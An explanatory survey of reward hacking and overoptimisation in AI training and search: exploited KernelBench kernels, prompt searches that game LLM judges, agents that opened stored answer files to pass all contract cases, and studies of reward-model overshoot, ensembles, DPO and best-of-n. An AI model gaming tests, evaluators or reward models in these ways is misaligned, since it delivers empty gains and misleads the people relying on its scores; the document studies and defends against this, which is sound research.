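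*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common exploits on KernelBench, the benchmark on which Sakana tested its kernels. Some programs contain a new kernel but never call it, and use an existing library instead. Others do nothing, which makes them very fast, and they pass the test if the evaluator reads the output from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation.

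In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks. In each generation, language models proposed eight kernels, other language models screened them for errors, and the best four ran on the hardware. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when the team excluded more than 80 flawed tasks.

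Correctness tests alone could not have prevented this. In most of the excluded tasks the reference code was inefficient, so any competent kernel looked fast. In another, a flaw in the task made the last steps of the calculation give the same result whatever the input, so a kernel that returned that constant was correct and ran 124 times as fast as the reference.

The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. The search still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark for the forward pass, in which a neural network computes its output. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. Much of the apparent progress thus disappeared under stricter tests, but some of it was real. Overfitting remained because the search still measured speed on only one input size. When Lange and colleagues tried other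 sizes on three tasks, the kernels lost some of their advantage on two of them.

Later work has treated passing the tests as only the first check. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, a reviewer examines the fastest kernel that passed the correctness tests. If the kernel games the task or merely calls PyTorch, the reviewer rejects it and moves to the next fastest. This protects the comparison, but it happens after the search has finished, so it does not change what the search was rewarded for.

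*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how the problem grows with more search. Three leading models optimised against a public set of tests while a second, more realistic set was kept hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving the hidden one, and on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design tasks, 46.8% did. The overall share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. These figures include cases where hidden performance stayed flat as well as those where it fell, so they are an upper limit on how often the agents overshot in the strict sense.

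The same experiments tested a fix in which the agent reviewed its own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score. On KernelBench, this cut the share of empty gains by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it did not consistently reduce them, and in some settings it made the problem worse. All these exploits are in the code that the search produces. Coding agents can also learn exploits through gradient training, which a later section covers.

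### Rewriting the instructions

Prompt optimisation searches for better instructions for a language model without changing the model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of such searches in commercial contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. One language model did the task, and for much of the work a second, the judge, scored the results. A third proposed edits to the prompt. In its final version, the system kept an edit if it raised the pass rate on the test cases or left it unchanged, but stopped the search after three rounds without improvement.

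In one case the judge compared an agent's explanation of a faulty contract clause with a human reviewer's, and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The search found a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

The size of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is uncertain because both rates may be based on few cases. The suites in which Wahi scored explanations separately had at most 19 cases each. If both rates come from one of these suites, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15, so the rates were calculated from different numbers of cases.

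True performance stayed level in that example, but in another it fell. A bug in the data pipeline had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as an error, so the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

A third search, meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the software that read them filled in a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder prompt. A person found the mistake during an audit.

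### Weights, selection and prompts compared

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites the keyword case and compares prompt search with training a model's weights and with selecting among its outputs. Its main illustration is a calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. The paper reports no new experiments on language models.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
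|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e. Best-of-n selection with this proxy raises the average to 0.68 at n = 8, but at larger n the average falls towards 0.10 because the selection returns e almost every time. With an idealised form of weight training, which can redistribute probability freely but is penalised for KL divergence, the average peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty. Wahi models a prompt as a push of limited strength along one fixed direction. With this push, the average ends at 0.60 because the push cannot concentrate the probability on e.

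Proxy B overrates output a, the most common one. With this proxy, weight training and selection lower the true reward from the start, and the prompt ends with a true reward of 0.04. A limit on how far a prompt can move the model therefore protects against exploits that are initially rare, but not against one that is already common. Real prompts can push the model in more than one direction, so we can't use this calculation to rank the three methods in general.

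Prompt search also lacks a convenient measure of how far an edit moves the model's behaviour. In best-of-n, the number of samples limits the KL divergence, and a training run can penalise divergence directly. The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect, because one added line can change most of a model's answers. However, people can read a prompt and undo a bad edit, which is much harder with a change to billions of parameters.

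### What stricter checks did for prompt search

Wahi first tried to repair the code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions, but progress stalled. The judge initially agreed exactly with the reference rating on 46.3% of 54 code directories. Four rounds of tighter definitions, caps on scores and added verification steps brought no improvement, with agreement staying between 42.6% and 46.3%. A fifth change told the judge to write its reasons before the score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The evidence that this change helped is thin, because the gain was only from 25 directories to 28 in a single run, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

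Removing the opportunity to cheat worked better than asking for better judgement. In early tests the agents could open files, and some found stored results that contained the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases of a contract suite, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1%. The cheating was discovered by accident, because one case had a faulty reference answer that counted a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, so no honest agent could have passed it. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

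The current system also applies fixed rules that a language model cannot overrule. They cap the number of edits and examples per round, and they reject prompts that the software can no longer read or that tell the agent to open files. Over roughly 50 rounds, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were edits that a reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

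The search still made progress under these controls. On the largest suite, the optimised prompt passed nine more of the 81 cases used in the search and two more of the 19 held back. The gains are nearly equal, at 11.1 and 10.5 percentage points, but two cases are weak evidence that the improvement carries over to new contracts.

The keyword exploit is harder to rule out. A prompt that adds vocabulary the judge rewards can be short, readable and free of forbidden instructions, so it can satisfy every fixed rule. Held-out cases do not expose the exploit if the same judge scores them, because the wording also earns credit on new contracts. In Wahi's example, the gain looked empty only when compared with the agent's precision at finding defects, which the new wording could not raise.

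## OpenAI's measurement of overshoot against a reward model

Wahi's examples compare scores before and after a prompt search, so they don't show how much optimisation it takes before true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes throughout optimisation against reward models. They described its rise and fall with a two-coefficient formula that was accurate enough to predict results they had not yet collected.

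### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used the set-up of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow written instructions. The starting policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already learned from human demonstrations. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human judges, and smaller proxy models learned from most of those labels. The researchers shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

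They optimised against each proxy in two ways, with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

The paper includes the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
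|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.897 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.900 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up as n grows, but the gold score jumps around. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

### The two fitted laws

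Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They chose d because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With R for true reward, the formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Reinforcement learning here means the PPO runs. The coefficient a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the optimiser.

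Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They tried versions without this fault, but these either predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra coefficient.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it held for data collected after Gao and colleagues chose it. At that point they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to low divergences and checked it against higher ones, but they chose that formula after seeing the higher-divergence data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score grew roughly in proportion to d.

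### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd and the peak is at

d = a / (2b).

The peak's height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as a/(2b), but that is the peak's position.) True reward returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak.

For reinforcement learning, R = ad − b d log d, and the slope is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

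d = exp(a/b − 1),

and its height is b times that distance.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are not from the experiment, the peak for best-of-n is at d = 2, or 4 nats. This corresponds to an n of about 147.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
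| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n overshoots slowly because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In this example, someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would see a drop of 0.05 from the peak and could easily mistake the curve for a plateau. The drop becomes obvious only with tens of thousands of samples.

The peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to the coefficients. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, again chosen for illustration, the peak is at about 16 nats, with a height of 1.0. If b drops to 0.20, the peak moves to 55 nats. The same change in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 to 6.25 nats.

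### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

In the experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak and to fall from it. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At any given divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and overshot less, so it would seem to be the gentler optimiser if judged by KL divergence alone.

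Plotting true reward against proxy reward mostly removes this difference. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaks higher.

KL divergence cannot be used to compare the two methods because it also counts changes that affect neither score. Suppose that training makes a policy begin every answer with a phrase that it used to choose once in a thousand answers, and that the phrase affects neither reward model's score. This change alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence, which is more than the total for best-of-1,000. Best-of-n has no such side effects because it favours an output only for its proxy score. Training adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, so side effects are hard to avoid.

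A turning point at 4 nats for one method and 16 for another therefore doesn't show which has optimised harder. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method, where it gave clean trends, but not for comparing different methods. Proxy reward is a better scale for comparing methods, but it is imperfect because the same proxy reward can correspond to different true rewards.

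### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Optimisation overshot less against larger reward models. Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the amount of data fixed and varied the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* varied. As the proxy grew, *b* fell, which moved the peak further out and made it higher. This regularity lets researchers estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size without running the full experiment.

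More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss (a measure of prediction error) of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. New comparisons therefore helped much more than extra training on old ones, and the gold scores after optimisation showed the same pattern. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results.

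The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. The next section covers a law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026, which addresses this gap. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data, but they found only weak support for this.

Policy size had little effect on overshoot. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than the usual one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from optimisation. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger policy did not find the proxy's mistakes sooner, although a more capable policy might be expected to. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed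 a trend.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers often try to prevent overshoot by subtracting a penalty from the reward,

r(y) − λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where r(y) is the proxy reward of output y and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals λ times the KL divergence, so it discourages the policy from moving far from its start.

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several values of λ, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same true reward. The penalty made a run settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against KL divergence, which a developer could also do by stopping an ordinary run early.

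They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and this seemed to lead to less overshoot than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

### Which Goodhart effects the coefficients reflect

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law. They interpret the gap between the slope of the proxy score and the coefficient a as the amount of regressional Goodhart, in which optimising the proxy also selects for noise in its scores. They attribute the declining term, with the coefficient b, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. On this interpretation, b is smaller for larger proxies because they generalise better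 to unfamiliar outputs.

This is an interpretation, since no experiment separated the two effects. Causal Goodhart would look the same as regressional Goodhart in the data. The argument also assumes that noise alone cannot make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues proved this for noise that is normally distributed or confined to a very small range, but heavy-tailed error can behave differently, as a later section explains.

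They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

### Ensembles of reward models

If some of a proxy's errors are accidents of its training, other proxies may not share them. An output that exploits one proxy would then get low scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) with five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seeds determined the order of the data and the starting values of each network's final layer. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that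 rate.

They combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimisation takes the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is large when the proxies disagree.

Suppose that all five proxies give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. Averaging favours B, by 2.4 to 2. Worst-case scoring favours A, by 2 to 1. Uncertainty-weighted scoring, which here subtracts 0.5 times the variance from the average, also favours A, by 2 to −1.5. One faulty proxy therefore decides the result under averaging, but not under the two conservative methods.

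With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overshoot from either conservative method, even with noisy labels. Averaging overshot when labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The experiment ended at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, so the conservative methods may only have moved the peak beyond that point.

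With PPO, the conservative methods only reduced overshoot. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, which kept the final gold score considerably lower. The penalty was therefore more useful with an ensemble than Gao and colleagues' results would suggest for a penalty alone.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold score under ordinary PPO, then replaced three separate proxy reward models with one network that had three output layers. This network achieved gold scores similar to those of the full ensemble.

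Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons from real people. At each of three model sizes, they trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models with different seeds. For any one task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but their judgements of optimised outputs differed much more. Two reward models built from different language models picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

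This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single large proxy beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members all started from the same language model won 87.3% of the time, and one whose members started from five different models won 90%. In reinforcement learning, the more diverse ensembles also overshot least often, but they still overshot in some runs.

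Ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. A penalty for disagreement between members cannot prevent such exploits, because all the members give the bad output a high score.

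### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model, but their policies overshoot too. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the fact that the ideal result of training with a KL penalty has a known form: each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Working backwards, any policy π implies a reward

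r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

up to a constant for each question. DPO adjusts the policy directly so that the preferred answer in each pair has a higher implied reward than the rejected one. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. It used three model sizes and seven values of β, with GPT-4 comparing the summaries with human ones. With every method, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When a low β let the policy move far, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

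Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as their formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall but do not show which formula is right.

Policy size strongly affected overshoot, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Models with 1 billion parameters overshot almost at once. Models with 6.9 billion were less prone to it, and hardly overshot at all with IPO. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

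Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a question has three possible answers, equally likely at the start. In the data, one person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when these two answers are equally probable. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each of them 1% and the third answer 98%, although nobody has ever judged the third answer. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to outputs absent from the data.

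The turning point is also hard to detect from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting people's preferences had no visible relation to the win rate. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overshoot.

The pattern also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy against a rubric on medical questions. The gold score, measured on a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at its peak. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its highest value.

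### Repeated rounds of feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. The training data then covers the kind of answers the current policy writes, including any that exploited the old reward model.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total true reward is

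k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds therefore adds b d log k to the true reward. In the earlier example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, a single round peaks at d = 4.06 with a true reward of 1.0. Four shorter rounds covering the same total distance would reach 2.4. The formula also implies that k rounds could go k times as far and reach a peak k times as high. Gao and colleagues note that this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

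In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with the same gold model that Coste and colleagues had used. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from its original version each round, the score after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergences. But the improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overshoot remained after the fourth.

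Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when the models were small.

Restarting from the original policy was also the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overshot again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This was partly because its outputs had become less varied, which left less to choose from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement but could not recover the runs that had overshot badly.

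Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the least reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments don't test the formula directly, because it divides a fixed distance into short rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough to overshoot. Their results do suggest that fresh feedback works best when it arrives before the policy has gone far past the peak.

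### A gold model is not a person

Most of these experiments relied on a gold model, whose scores can also fail to match what people want. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-n chose the standard answer, "a sponge", at n = 10. At n = 30,000 it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, so by that measure the additional search had improved the answer.

Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that the rise and fall also occurs when people are the judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers used PPO to train a range of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.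 In best-of-n tests, summary quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when optimising for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap similar to BLEU, than when optimising for the learned reward models. These tests support the general shape of the curve, but they covered too few policies to establish a formula.

A simulation can also rank training methods correctly overall but misjudge individual ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators' ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ranking. But people gave a model trained with PPO a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%, while the simulated annotators gave the PPO model 46.8% and ChatGPT 61.4%. An error of that size would matter little when choosing between a good method and a bad one, but it could shift the apparent turning point of a training run.

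Eisenstein and colleagues judged outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. When they instead used a language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning that a gold model can hide part of the overshoot if it shares the proxy's errors.

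## Choosing the best of many samples: what shape the curve takes

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout.

### The ranking decides the curve

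As in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n, let u be an output's percentile in the ranking by proxy reward, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so that the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward of the outputs at percentile u, then the average true reward under best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The proxy affects this formula only through its ranking. An error that leaves the order of outputs unchanged, such as scoring every output ten points too high, never causes a decline, because the proxy still picks the same output as a perfect one. Even a proxy that sometimes ranks a worse output above a better one causes no decline as n grows, provided that average true reward never falls from one percentile to the next.

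Khalaf and colleagues tell the four shapes apart by the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking:

| Shape as n grows | Slope of r(u) at the bottom | Slope of r(u) at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | up | up |
| Gain then loss | up | down |
| Loss then gain | down | up |
| Immediate loss | down | down |

Their theorem has two main conditions, and best-of-n meets both. First, when n increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must always rise with the percentile u, so that probability shifts towards higher percentiles. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n must also rise with u. The true reward only has to be bounded.

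That last requirement is too weak. For example, r(u) = 0.2 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰ is bounded and slopes up at both ends, so the table predicts steady gain. But f(n) rises from 0.57 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 2, falls to 0.08 at about n = 90, and then climbs back towards 0.20. The proof fails because it counts the sign changes of a function that varies with n, while the result it relies on holds only for a fixed function.

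*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the correct version of the claim, which is that f(n) has no more turning points than r(u), though it can have fewer. The four shapes are therefore the only possible ones if r(u) turns at most once. Even then, the table can give the wrong shape, because an upward slope in r(u) at the bottom does not guarantee an initial gain. For example, with r(u) = u − 2u², true reward rises up to the 25th percentile and then falls, so the table predicts a gain followed by a loss. In fact f(n) = −n²/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which falls from the start. It is −0.17 at n = 1 and −0.33 at n = 2, and it approaches −1 as n grows.

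Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", limits how often the curve can turn. Despite its name, it doesn't imply that a decline always comes in the end, since two of the four shapes it allows end in a gain. A lasting decline requires true reward to fall among the outputs that the proxy ranks highest.

### A worked example

Let true reward be r(u) = u − u⁹. It rises with the proxy over most of the range, peaks at 0.68 near the 76th percentile, and drops to zero at the very top. Under best-of-n the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so

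f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 9).

| n | Average percentile of the chosen output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The best choice is n = 3. At n = 9, the result is exactly as good as a single random draw, and beyond that it is worse. Someone who looked only at the percentile column would see steady improvement.

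### How often true reward falls at the top

A test on ordinary outputs can easily miss a drop in true quality among the outputs that the reward model ranks highest. The chance that best-of-n picks an output from the top 1% of that ranking is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% at n = 10 and 47% at n = 64. A reward model could therefore rank the other 99% of outputs perfectly and still cause bad choices nearly half the time at n = 64.

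Gui and colleagues looked for such faults in public data containing 32 answers per question from each of four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, true reward rarely fell at the top of the ranking, and only in programming. They also used half of the data to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. The average true reward of the top-ranked answers reliably predicted where a cap would help, about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

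In a more controlled test, they generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had four reward models score them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to n = 256. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, the n with the highest accuracy fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was 6 percentage points below the peak. The missing question was apparently not the whole cause, because accuracy no longer clearly declined when the researchers kept the usual format and only masked the question.

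The other curves might not keep rising with more samples. A fault in the top δ of the ranking has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so results from 32 answers per question provide almost no evidence about the top 0.1%.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a less aggressive way of choosing. It draws n outputs as before, but picks output i with probability

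e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ),

where rᵢ is the output's proxy reward. (The original paper writes 1/λ for what Khalaf and colleagues call λ, and this formula follows them.) With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, then λ = 1 picks the top one 67% of the time and λ = 5 picks it 99% of the time.

If λ stays fixed while n grows, the result converges to the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, instead of moving ever further up the ranking. In the u − u⁹ example, with the percentile as the proxy reward, the best λ is about 3.5. With that λ, the average true reward approaches 0.47 as n grows, while that of ordinary best-of-n approaches zero. Soft selection therefore protects against drawing too many samples in this example, but ordinary best-of-3 still does slightly better, at 0.50.

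Choosing n or λ well requires knowledge of r(u). Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates it from a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then searches for the setting at which a little more optimisation makes no difference to average true reward. For best-of-n, this means solving

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

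In the example, the equation reduces to 1/(n + 1)² = 9/(n + 9)², and the solution is n = 3.

HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true scores. These can come from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer, and Khalaf and colleagues intend the calibration to happen only once. Some true scores are still necessary, because no one can tell from a proxy's own scores where it stops being reliable. HedgeTune also depends on the curve having one turning point. In the counterexample above, the equation has two solutions, one near the peak at n = 2 and one at the bottom of the dip near n = 90. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues have no guarantee of a single turning point, and they found the calculation numerically unstable with simple estimates.

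They also propose best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of samples at random around a chosen average and keeps the best sample. It has one setting instead of two, and for a given average percentile its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers used a reward model's scores as the true reward and built a faulty proxy by reversing the order of the best summaries. They counted a choice as a success if its true reward was at least 10% above that of a random summary. By this measure, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onwards, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries.

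The second experiment used the gold model from *AlpacaFarm*, proxies with 44 million parameters, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Some proxies were trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where best-of-n overshot, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached about the same peak and stayed there. For proxies that conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

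Soft selection helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, using 75 candidates and a score combining safety and task success. No single setting both maximised safe completions and minimised safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper describes the improvement as modest.

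### Coverage and the cost of a large n

Soft best-of-n requires someone to find the right λ. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what a selection method can guarantee when all we know about the reward model is its average error. Their answer depends on coverage, which describes how readily the starting policy produces good outputs. They measure it by

C = the average, over outputs y drawn from π*, of π*(y) / π₀(y),

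where π* is a good policy that we would like to match and π₀ is the starting policy. If π₀ solves a problem 1% of the time and π* writes the same correct solutions but nothing else, each solution is 100 times as probable under π*, so C is 100. A low C means good coverage.

Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on outputs of the starting policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once n is large enough relative to C, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most about

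C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n,

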